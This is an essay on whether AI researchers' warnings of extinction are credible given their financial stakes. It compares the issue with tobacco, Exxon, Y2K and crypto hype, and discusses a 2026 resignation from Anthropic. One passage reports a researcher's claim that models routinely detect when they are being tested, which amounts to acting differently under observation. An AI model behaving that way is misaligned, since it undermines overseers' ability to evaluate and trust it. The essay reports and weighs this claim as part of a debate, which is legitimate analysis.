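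Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), answered the thread within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He thought the risk from present models was low but feared what they might build. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

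The Supreme Court's distinction in *Williamson* helps in weighing Hubinger's statements. His admission that Anthropic had no plan deserves a good deal of credit, because it embarrassed his employer weeks before it offered shares to the public and reflected badly on his own work. His estimate of 10 percent harmed him less obviously, since critics think such numbers help to sell AI. He also did not resign. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees his reply and Coxon's resignation as two responses to the same trap, in which everyone thinks the danger is real but doesn't think they can stop alone.

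### What people made of it

Coxon's supporters put much weight on the money he gave up. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) writes that he backed his words with his own money by giving up his Anthropic shares. But she also complains that he gave no proof, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. She quotes two other journalists who agree. Taylor Lorenz accused him of spreading fear without evidence of specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed no secret company information. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" and says he only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves.

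Hostile readers questioned his motives or his judgment. Wonkette's *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) mocks him as a man having a breakdown after four months in a job, and suggests that people took him seriously because the panic was good for share prices. Some of those who want faster AI development suspected a plot to bring in rules that favour the largest companies. The publicity was partly organised. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that he decided to leave on his own and then took advice from people in AI safety, and researchers at non-profit groups quickly spread his posts. This helps explain how an unknown man reached 115 million views in a day, but it is a weaker explanation of why he left. The theory that he was working for the big companies is also hard to reconcile with his protest in November, when he stood outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading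 and said the company should refuse to build AI that builds its own successors.

Another objection, which Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Marcus defends Coxon against what Marcus calls lies about his career, including claims that he was a junior employee and a Democratic operative. But Marcus thinks that years of such warnings have mainly made the companies richer, because investors "toss in billions more" each time.

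### Fame and the next job

People who give up money may receive other rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares had a bestseller. Coxon went from obscurity to CNN in a day, and the singer Sheryl Crow told her followers to listen to him. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists a 2025 grant of about $2 million, funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Coxon, too, plans to work for a non-profit organisation.

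These rewards weaken the signal only if people could expect them when they decided. Kokotajlo risked his own savings, and the grant, which came a year later, funds an organisation. Coxon had little reason to expect fame, since more senior people had said much the same to far less effect on at least four occasions since 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Future resignations will be harder to interpret, because anyone who leaves an AI company now has seen how famous Coxon became.

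The effect of warning on a person's standing among colleagues is harder to judge. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviews AI researchers off the record, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. Someone who warns of extinction may therefore lose respect among people building AI products but gain it among safety researchers. Which group matters more depends on the person, and a researcher whose friends all work in safety might find staying quiet more uncomfortable than warning.

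### Who pays for AI safety work

Many safety groups depend on donations from people who have also invested in AI companies. Fortune (2020), for example, describes Tallinn as a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and an early backer of OpenAI. When Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, among the others.

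Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the money distributed by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki gives a rough, second-hand estimate that he owned between 0.8 and 2.5 percent of Anthropic in early 2026. It also says that he moved $500 million of his shares into a non-profit vehicle in November 2025. There are also personal ties. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei, who is now Anthropic's president. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic.

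Much more money may follow. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the 80 percent of their shares that the founders have promised to give away at $112 billion, based on the offer price. That promise is not legally binding, according to Anthropic's listing documents as reported in Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). At least 50 current and former staff have pledged a tenth of their income to charity, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026), and Takvim counts both Hubinger and Coxon among those who have made giving pledges. Securities filings also show that the founders offered $1.96 billion of their shares in the listing for themselves, about 1.4 percent of what they held, according to Bourgi's *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO*.

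A donor who gives away shares no longer profits if they rise, but the causes he supports still benefit. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a non-profit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI hired Redwood to help investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so the main donor behind one of OpenAI's investigators held shares in OpenAI's closest competitor. Readers of Redwood's work ought to know this, though it doesn't show that the findings were biased.

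It is less clear that this money leads to exaggerated warnings. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A long pause would have hurt his investment, although a cynic could say that a short one helped companies that had not yet caught up with GPT-4. Groups that depend on Anthropic's wealth have a more obvious reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic than to overstate the danger of AI in general.

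### If they believe it, why do they build it?

Resignations are rare, and most people who say they fear AI still work on it. Critics take this as proof that they don't mean it. The usual answer is that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better for careful people to be among the first. Wonkette quotes Dario Amodei's version from September 2026, in which refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This reasoning is at least coherent, since someone who believes the risk of catastrophe is 12 percent if a careless company leads and 10 percent if his own does can still decide to build.

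The argument holds only if the race would go on at the same speed without the careful company, and the industry's history gives reason to doubt that. OpenAI's founders meant it as a counterweight to Google and DeepMind. Several of its researchers then left to start Anthropic, which they thought would be safer. Each new company was meant to make the race less dangerous, but it also gave the others another competitor to fear. Coxon told Axios that at Anthropic there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. In his thread he argued that anyone who enters such a race should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists, and that a private company should not make that choice for everyone. Almost any company could also use the argument to justify continuing, since it can nearly always point to someone less careful.

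Sun found other motives in her interviews. Some researchers are optimistic about what AI will do for people, and some think it will arrive whether or not they work on it. Others want to secure their own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass". She also met influential people who cared little whether humans stayed in charge, though she does not think that view is common inside the companies. Marcus finds it terrifying that people who fear the technology have talked themselves into continuing to work on it.

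An ordinary researcher has a simpler reason to stay. If he resigns, he loses his pay, but his employer can replace him and the danger hardly changes. Staying is therefore weak evidence that he does not believe in the danger, just as flying on holiday is weak evidence that someone does not believe in climate change. This excuse is weaker for a chief executive such as Amodei, whose decision could change how fast the whole industry moves, so critics can reasonably ask more of him than of a researcher such as Hubinger.

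### Sincere people who were wrong

Giving up money for a belief shows much more about whether a person holds it than about whether it is true. In 2011 Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements warning that Judgment Day would come on 21 May. Nobody could doubt that he meant it, but the hour passed and nothing happened. Prasad gives a more respectable example of a mistaken prediction, from medicine. Francis Collins, who led the American effort to map the human genome, promised that by 2015 doctors would use genetics to choose a patient's blood pressure pill.

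Insiders' warnings are more credible when they have seen something that others can check. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, broke a confidentiality agreement in the 1990s to describe how the company manipulated nicotine. He knew the chemistry, and company documents could confirm what he said. Some of Coxon's testimony can also be checked. He told Axios that models detecting when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of working with them, and other researchers can look for that. His forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030 depends on guesses about how fast models will improve and how well people will respond. Three years of pretraining research gave him no special insight into how well people would respond.

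Still, the resignations are some evidence about the danger itself. People inside frontier companies see new models before the public does, and someone about to lose a great deal of money has a strong incentive to check their reasoning first. Others besides Coxon also left in 2026. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety staff in August to work at METR, a group that tests AI models. But these companies employ thousands of people, and a few would probably leave in alarm even if the danger were small. Those who saw the same models and were not worried had no reason to post about it.

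## Which way does a financial stake usually bend judgments of risk?

In the industries that researchers have studied most closely, people with a financial stake in a product have usually played down its harms. Coxon's critics assumed the opposite, that his shares in OpenAI gave him a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI. People who sell protection against a danger do gain by exaggerating it, and AI companies sell some protection too.

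### How a stake changes what people believe

A stake can distort people's judgment without making them lie. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, and they usually think harder and look at more evidence. People with a directional goal want one particular answer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support it and build a case they think would convince a neutral observer. For example, students who hope to do well may recall their past successes more readily than their failures. They feel objective because they don't notice that they have searched only part of what they know.

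Kunda also argues that people accept an unwelcome conclusion when they cannot put together a reasonable case against it. This limit does little to constrain estimates of AI catastrophe, because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. A clever person can make a respectable case for a risk of 0.1 percent or of 50 percent, so a financial stake could shift their estimate a lot, toward whichever answer they would like to be true.

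For years, critics of this research objected that people's expectations might have nothing to do with their wishes. A student with good marks may expect more of them because she has had them before. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to opposing sides of a dispute, which determined what they would want to believe. The study gave 98 business students at two American universities the same 27 pages about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Half the students played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and half played the driver. Each student guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading the same file, and earned a reward for a close guess. The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle the case, and every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees. The outcome counted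 towards their course grades.

In the 26 of 49 pairs that received no further instructions, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged $21,783 higher than the drivers', a wide gap given that the judge had awarded $30,560. About a third of these pairs failed to settle. The students in the other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero, and one pair failed to settle. Because the students were assigned their sides at random, their earlier opinions cannot explain the gap between the two sides' guesses. They also had a reason to guess accurately, so they probably believed their guesses.

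Warning people about the bias did not help. In the earlier experiments that Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, students who had heard about it expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. The law professor Dan Kahan, quoted in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, says that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too, and that people who see it only in those who disagree with them may be showing a symptom of it. Many people on both sides of the argument about AI see it only in their opponents.

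Listing the weaknesses of one's own case may reduce bias less reliably than it first appeared. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, quote the original instructions, which told students that plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may have corrected for that. Stark and Milyavsky cut a sentence they thought too suggestive and ran a similar study with 468 law students. Listing weaknesses still reduced the bias in predictions of the judge's award, but not in opinions of what would be fair. They also note that other researchers tried the method on practising lawyers with real cases and found that it did not work, perhaps because the lawyers had more invested in the result. AI executives also have far more at stake than the students did.

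### Tobacco, drugs and oil

The strongest effect comes from research on tobacco. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 39 that concluded passive smoking was not harmful, 29 were written by people with ties to the tobacco industry. According to BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, 94 percent of all reviews by writers with such ties reached that conclusion. The share among the other reviews works out at about 13 percent. Two assessors also rated each review's quality without knowing who had written it. After adjusting for quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "not harmful" verdict were still about 88 times higher for writers with industry ties, although with so few reviews the true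 figure could lie anywhere between 16 and 477.

The money need not have changed anybody's mind, since a tobacco company can hire scientists who already doubt the danger. But sometimes the funder intervened. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a Philip Morris-funded review of the causes of cot death, whose author played down the role of secondhand smoke after company executives commented on a draft. Published estimates at the time associated secondhand smoke with 1.4 to 5.1 times the usual odds of cot death, so the change could have misled parents about a serious risk.

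Medical research shows a much milder effect. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pools papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 27 percent more likely to report that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study methods found no general weakness in them, so the bias probably came from choices those checks miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak competitor. Side effects are the closest match to a warning about AI, but the review had only four papers on them, and the results were too uncertain to show a difference in either direction. The review is therefore good evidence that companies oversell benefits, but it doesn't establish that they hide harm.

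The oil company Exxon is a different case because its scientists judged the danger correctly, while most of its public statements on global warming promoted doubt. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers and found 16 forecasts that company scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the method of comparison, 63 to 83 percent of the forecasts agreed with the temperatures that followed. On average, the scientists expected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as independent researchers did. Two of the three researchers disclose that they have advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell the companies' shares, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature records.

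Exxon therefore shows that a company can mislead the public without its scientists deceiving themselves. If AI companies behaved the same way, their staff would be more frightened in private than their executives sounded in public. Coxon's account of frightened executives fits this pattern, though it is only one man's testimony. The bluntest version of the hype objection predicts alarming speeches and calm internal memos instead.

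### People who sell the remedy

A company that sells protection gains when customers overestimate the danger. Medical critics call one form of this disease-mongering. In 2002 the journalist Ray Moynihan and two colleagues described in the *BMJ* how Australian newspapers had reported on the emotional trauma of baldness at about the time regulators approved a hair-growth drug made by Merck. Readers did not learn that Merck had paid for the study and the institute mentioned in one article. In computer security, the antivirus company McAfee announced in 2009 that data theft and cybercrime had cost businesses $1 trillion in a year. Academics who had worked on its report later told ProPublica that they objected to the figure.

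The best-known warning of this kind is the "millennium bug", or Y2K. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Companies and governments spent as much as $500 billion on preparations, and few serious failures followed. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of this money was wasted. His main evidence is that countries that had done much less, such as Italy, fared about as well as the United States and Australia, and so did small firms that had done nothing.

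Martyn Thomas, who led the consultancy Deloitte's international work on the bug, replies in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that late starters benefited from repairs and software tools that others had already paid for. He also cites estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion, about half as much per telephone line as the United States. The serious faults he lists include a British case in which hospital software miscalculated women's ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. Peter de Jager, who had campaigned on the problem for years, says in The Irish Times' *Y2K* that organisations paid because their systems had stopped working when they tested them with the new date.

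Quiggin and Thomas both have positions to defend, which makes their points of agreement notable. Quiggin had written in an Australian newspaper in September 1999 that the millennium bug might never cause trouble, and Thomas had sold fixes for it. Thomas admits that people exaggerated the threat "to some extent", and that suppliers and consultants with something to sell were partly responsible. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment that they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it. Quiggin accepts that the repairs prevented some minor problems.

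Quiggin also thinks the sellers only amplified an existing worry, and that fear of blame did more to drive the spending. A manager who repaired systems only when they failed would save his firm some money, but he risked a lawsuit if anything important broke. A manager who overspent was safe, because he could credit the spending when nothing went wrong. This explanation applies poorly to extinction, which would leave nobody to blame the expert who had said AI was safe. It fits smaller AI disasters better, because survivors could ask who had ignored the warnings.

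### A company that sells both the product and its safety

Some computer suppliers were in much the same position as an AI company, because they had sold the faulty equipment and could sell the replacement. A 1996 briefing for British members of parliament, which Thomas quotes, criticised the main computer and software companies for not dealing with the problem earlier. By 1997 auditors were demanding proof that their clients' systems would work, and many suppliers pressed customers into upgrades they did not need. The suppliers had the strongest reason to talk up the fault once customers had to pay to fix it.

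By this test, Anthropic looks more like a seller of remedies when it warns about hacking than when it warns about extinction. A bank that fears Mythos can use Mythos to find the flaws in its own software, which is why Altman compared the offer to selling bomb shelters. No customer can buy protection from superintelligence in the same way. Most people who warn of extinction propose building AI more slowly or not at all, which would reduce sales. On extinction, an AI company is therefore closer to a tobacco company, which loses money if people take the danger seriously enough to act.

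However, a company can sell itself as the safest supplier of something dangerous. That gives it a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI in general while reassuring customers about its own models. Anthropic does some of the first, but Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence is unlikely to reassure them.

The comparison with tobacco has another weakness. Cigarette companies faced claims from people who were already ill, so admitting the harm could have ruined them, whereas an AI company can talk about extinction without facing claims from victims. Technology companies do argue like the tobacco industry when the harm has already happened and someone seeks compensation. Kayser-Bril gives an example from March 2026, when experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies for addictive design. So an AI executive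 who speaks freely about extinction may still play down harms that could cost the company money now.

### The stakes of believers and sceptics

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the lesson of tobacco and oil to AI. In a solo 2021 paper, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, he argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI will find it very difficult to accept that it may be unsafe. He says they fear that any concession could lead to more regulation, a moratorium or a ban. He adds that a machine smarter than people could threaten their sense of self-worth, which would give even a researcher without shares a reason to reject the idea.

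This fits the surveys, in which industry researchers were about as worried as academics or slightly less. But Yampolskiy measured nothing himself and relies on the comparison with other industries. He also defines "denial" as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk, by which he means the consensus of the AI safety community. Many people joined that community because they were already worried, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among climate scientists. Yampolskiy belongs to it and has built his career on the danger of AI.

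Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, thinks the incentives instead favour exaggerating AI's dangers. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his letter in his company's newsletter, The Batch, lists reasons to spread fear: attracting investors, burdening competitors with rules, playing the saviour who will protect everyone from other people's dangerous AI, and building a business that helps AI companies comply with new safety laws. Ng accuses a prominent backer of California's SB 1047 of that last conflict of interest but does not name him. He probably meant Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill and who had co-founded a company that tests AI systems for safety. Hendrycks gave up his shares in the company after critics complained. This is the AI debate's closest parallel to the Y2K contractors, although the stake belonged to a campaigner and not to a frontier company.

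Ng also describes how alarm can grow without a financial motive. He has seen people make mild statements about the dangers of AI, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist over time. After a few such statements, he suggests, they feel obliged to stay consistent with what they said before. That is plausible, but sceptics get praise too, and a scientist famous for mocking doomsayers would find it just as hard to back down.

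Ng has been consistent for years. In 2015, when he was chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After the 2023 extinction statement, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction, but he promised, out of respect for Hinton and Bengio, to keep an open mind and talk to people who disagreed with him. By the time of the later letter, he was calling such fears closer to science fiction than to science. He may have listened carefully and found the arguments weak, or he may have been biased in how he heard them, like the students who read the case file in the experiment.

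Ng certainly has a stake. He runs a fund that starts AI companies and a business that teaches people to use AI, and strict rules or widespread fear could hurt both. He also joined Amazon's board in 2024. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so he might profit a little if talk of doom really did raise Anthropic's value. His interests, like Coxon's shares in OpenAI, create incentives both to play down the risk and to play it up.

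The same is true of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and told the BBC in 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which stood to lose from strict rules on its free models. But he was not simply repeating the company's line, because he insisted that language models would never lead to human-level intelligence while Meta was spending billions on them. He later left to found a start-up that works on a different kind of AI, so his earlier criticism of language models is now also a reason to invest in his company.

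Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his shares should therefore discount LeCun's and Ng's reassurances too. If the research on tobacco is any guide, the reassurances should be discounted more, because makers of risky products usually offer reassurances. Listening only to people without shares in AI companies doesn't produce agreement, since Bengio and Bender, both academics, disagree completely about whether the danger is real.

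These studies make it reasonable to expect, though only tentatively, that a financial stake in AI will more often lead people to underrate its dangers than to exaggerate them. Researchers have measured the effects of industry money on medical studies far more carefully than they have measured how much people who sell remedies exaggerate dangers, so nobody knows which incentive is stronger in a company that has both. Independent scientists could also study tobacco's victims and the patients who took drugs, but they have no victims of an AI catastrophe to study.

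An average also cannot establish one person's motives. Ng concedes that anyone's particular motives are "hard to guess" and says he therefore prefers to argue about what a policy would do. A rule about motives can easily go wrong in a single case. For example, a reader in 1995 who rejected every review of passive smoking by someone with tobacco industry ties would have discarded about two that went against the industry and kept about ten that wrongly called passive smoking harmless.

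## Are AI researchers like the promoters of cryptocurrency and virtual reality?

Some critics compare AI researchers to the promoters of cryptocurrency and virtual reality, who exaggerated what their products could do. During the boom of 2021, investors in cryptocurrency promised that it would replace banks. That year Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook's parent company Meta, after the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which he expected people to work and shop. The promoters had money in these technologies and said the world was about to change, but most people went on living as before. AI researchers often have money in AI and expect it to change everything, so the critics conclude that they are probably wrong too.

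This is a reference-class argument, which judges a new case by how similar cases turned out. It is appealing because a listener can follow it without understanding language models or guessing whether Altman is sincere. Journalists often rely on it. Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that the media have "PTSD from the crypto era", and that her editors almost always ask whether what she writes about AI's abilities is just marketing. Jones adds the example of Elon Musk, who promised fifteen years ago that a man would walk on Mars within ten years. The argument works if the earlier insiders were wrong, and if AI resembles their technologies in whatever made them wrong.

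### What became of the forecasts

In March 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts in information technology when they expected 21 changes to happen. *Deep Shift* (2015) gives the results from 816 responses, including answers to a question about blockchain, the shared digital ledger that records who owns a cryptocurrency. In February 2022 the technology advisory firm Gartner (2022) published a forecast about the metaverse. A few months later Pew Research Center (2022) reported what 624 technology experts thought of its prospects, though they were not a scientific sample. Zuckerberg once hoped to reach a billion people, according to Fortune (2024).

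| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of world GDP is "stored on blockchain technology" by 2025 | 57.9 percent of those who answered the World Economic Forum | Cryptocurrencies were worth about 2.5 percent of world GDP at the end of 2025 |
| A quarter of people spend an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026 | Gartner | No such shared world exists |
| The metaverse is part of daily life for half a billion people by 2040 | 54 percent of the experts asked by Pew Research Center; 46 percent disagreed | Too early to tell |
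| The metaverse reaches a billion people | Zuckerberg | Meta no longer develops its main virtual world, and the division behind it has lost about $92 billion |

The blockchain forecast missed by a factor of four. Cryptocurrencies were worth $2.96 trillion in mid-December 2025, according to ActionForex's *Crypto Rebound Fades With a 40% Drop Possible*. The IMF (2025) projected that year's world output at $117.2 trillion, so a tenth would have been almost $12 trillion. The average date in the survey was 2027, but the Forum had left out everyone who answered "never". By 4 December 2026 the value of cryptocurrencies had fallen to $1.93 trillion, according to Haldane and Shukla's *Bitcoin slides to two-year low as AI, quantum computing fears shake crypto*, and it would now have to grow more than sixfold to reach a tenth of world output by 2027.

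Comparing the price of an asset with a year's output is crude, but the Forum did the same when it calculated that bitcoin equalled 0.025 percent of GDP in 2015. By that measure, cryptocurrency grew about a hundredfold in ten years. The respondents were right to expect enormous growth, but the Forum had also expected blockchains to hold property records and bring banking to the poor. Most of the growth instead came from people buying coins in the hope of selling them for more.

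Gartner's forecast is harder to score than it looks, because its definition covered any device, including tablets, and a generous judge might count hours spent in online games. But Gartner also expected people's separate online activities to move into a single environment with its own economy, and that has not happened.

Virtual reality accounts for only part of the losses at Meta's Reality Labs division. Sims (2026), in *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026*, puts those losses at about $88 billion between late 2020 and the middle of 2026, and KultureGeek's *Meta Quest* (2026) gives another $4.13 billion for the following quarter. But the division also makes smart glasses, which are selling much better than headsets, and Outlook Respawn reports that Meta planned to devote about 70 percent of the division's operating budget to glasses and other wearables. Zuckerberg has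 not given up on virtual reality, and says Meta will launch new headsets only when it has made a major advance.

The companies and their investors therefore oversold both technologies, but experts in general were much less sure. Pew's experts split almost evenly, and 39 percent of business respondents in Deloitte's *2018 global blockchain survey* (2018) already called blockchain "overhyped".

Other answers in the Forum's survey support the critics more. About 78 percent of respondents expected a tenth of cars on American roads to be driverless by 2025, and 82 percent expected implantable mobile phones to be on sale by then. Both forecasts were badly wrong. Technology executives evidently expect most things too soon, including driverless cars, which are an application of AI.

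### Promises and warnings

The promoters of cryptocurrency and the metaverse promised benefits. In September 2015, three months before OpenAI's founders announced their company, the Forum published a list of possible good and bad effects for most of the changes in its survey. It gave six benefits and no harms for bitcoin and the blockchain, but eight harms for AI that makes decisions, the last of which was "Existential threat to humanity".

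When cryptocurrency faced a serious threat, its leaders disagreed about whether to admit it. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency and several technology companies urged organisations to adopt stronger encryption. Binance's co-chief executive called the fears for cryptocurrency overblown, while the head of Coinbase told his staff he was declaring a "code red", according to *Crypto market value plunges below $2 trillion after big tech encryption warning* (2026). Neither man had an interest in making the threat sound worse to the public.

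AI executives issue both promises and warnings. Their promises sound like those of the cryptocurrency boom. Jones mocks Altman for predicting "Universal extreme wealth for everybody". Sun says that members of the public who hear AI executives talk about curing all diseases ask her where the cancer cure is. That is a fair question, and cryptocurrency's record is a good reason to keep asking it.

The comparison with cryptocurrency and virtual reality gives some reason to doubt the warnings, because they assume, as the promises do, that AI will become immensely powerful. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, it would probably bring neither universal wealth nor extinction. But the case for an AI catastrophe also depends on the claim that people would be unable to control a machine much more capable than they are, and nothing that happened to bitcoin or virtual reality bears on that claim.

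The comparison can also discredit optimists. Meta (2026) quotes Zuckerberg promising "personal superintelligence for everyone" and, in the same announcement, forecasts losses of $18 to 19 billion this year in the division he built for the metaverse. Anyone who remembers what he promised about the metaverse has reason to doubt this new promise, but he has mostly played down the danger of AI.

### What people without a stake thought

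Technologists who understood cryptocurrency and did not sell it publicly disputed its promoters' claims. In the *Letter in Support of Responsible Fintech Policy* (2022), Sal Bayat, Tim Bray, Grady Booch and 23 others urged Congress to reject a story "peddled by those with a financial stake". One of their technical reasons was that nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain, so nobody can undo a fraud. After more than thirteen years of development, they wrote, the technology was still a "solution in search of a problem". According to Diehl's *Congressional Letter Campaign*, 1,700 scientists and technologists had signed the letter by the time the organisers delivered it.

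The signatories chose themselves, so the letter is not a survey. Some people without an obvious stake also disagreed with it. The Block's *Open letter to Congress highlights rift among technologists over blockchains* describes a reply from 20 human rights activists, who valued cryptocurrency as a defence against "monetary colonialism". But they defended its usefulness to people with bad governments or banks, and they were not computer scientists vouching for the design.

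Independent experts are much more divided about AI. University researchers are about as worried as those in industry, though some academics, such as Bender, reject the warnings. The signatories of the cryptocurrency letter also disagree with one another about AI. One of them, the security expert Bruce Schneier, signed the extinction statement a year later. He said he did not expect extinction but thought AI should be taken as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Booch, another signatory of the cryptocurrency letter, gave a talk in 2016 called *Don't fear superintelligent AI*.

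Sun tests for hype by asking every group with a view, including academics, both political parties and independent experts. If many of them agree on a claim, she thinks it is probably not hype, and many do agree that AI could help people make weapons or attack computers. The claim that AI could wipe out humanity fails this test because too many well-informed people reject it. But it does much better than the claims for cryptocurrency did, because many experts with nothing to sell find it plausible.

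### Measured progress and actual use

People usually judged cryptocurrency's success by its price, which mainly shows what other investors will pay. AI researchers instead test their models by giving them tasks and counting how many the models get right.

One such test, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. Human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting a high score for its own model, and the test does not measure danger. Still, neither blockchain nor the metaverse ever improved at useful work at anything like this rate.

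Mathematics is a better test of whether the companies are exaggerating, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who profits from it. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check them, according to the Xena Project, which promotes checking proofs by computer. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error.

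Another result helped to push down the price of bitcoin. In the week when cryptocurrency's value fell below $2 trillion, Anthropic disclosed that its models had found theoretical weaknesses in some of the mathematics designed to protect data from quantum computers. Haldane and Shukla list this disclosure among the things that alarmed investors. Outside cryptographers examined the main attack and concluded that it did not break the American standards but would probably improve. The attack shows that the technology is not only hype, which investors' alarm alone would not show.

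People also use AI far more than they use cryptocurrency or virtual reality. PYMNTS's *Fed Report Shows Crypto Still Has an Everyday Use Problem* reports that 2 percent of American households in the Federal Reserve's annual survey bought or paid for something with cryptocurrency in 2025. About 10 percent of adults used or held it in any way, down from 12 percent in 2021, according to Digital Watch's *US crypto usage rises to 10% in 2025, Fed reports*. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products every week, although City AM's *The AI bubble has a name* reports that it missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

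Customers pay for AI, too. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at $50 billion a year, and Anthropic had recently reported $81 billion, according to Adevărul's *Lovitură pentru giganții AI*. Their combined sales are more than 70 times those of Meta's virtual-reality division, even counting its smart glasses.

However, AI can be widely used without being very useful. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Matthew Scherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, wrote in 2026 that AI had produced no measurable gain in productivity across the economy. He cites a 2025 study in which programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI while believing that it had sped them up. Later research is more favourable, but Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and releases of finished software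 by only 30 percent. So companies may well be overstating how quickly AI will transform the economy, even though the models are getting better.

The figures on progress and use show that AI does not share the main defect of blockchain and the metaverse, which was that most people had little use for them. But they do not measure the probability of AI catastrophe. More people own a smartphone than use ChatGPT, and hardly anyone fears that smartphones will cause a catastrophe.

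### What a crash would prove

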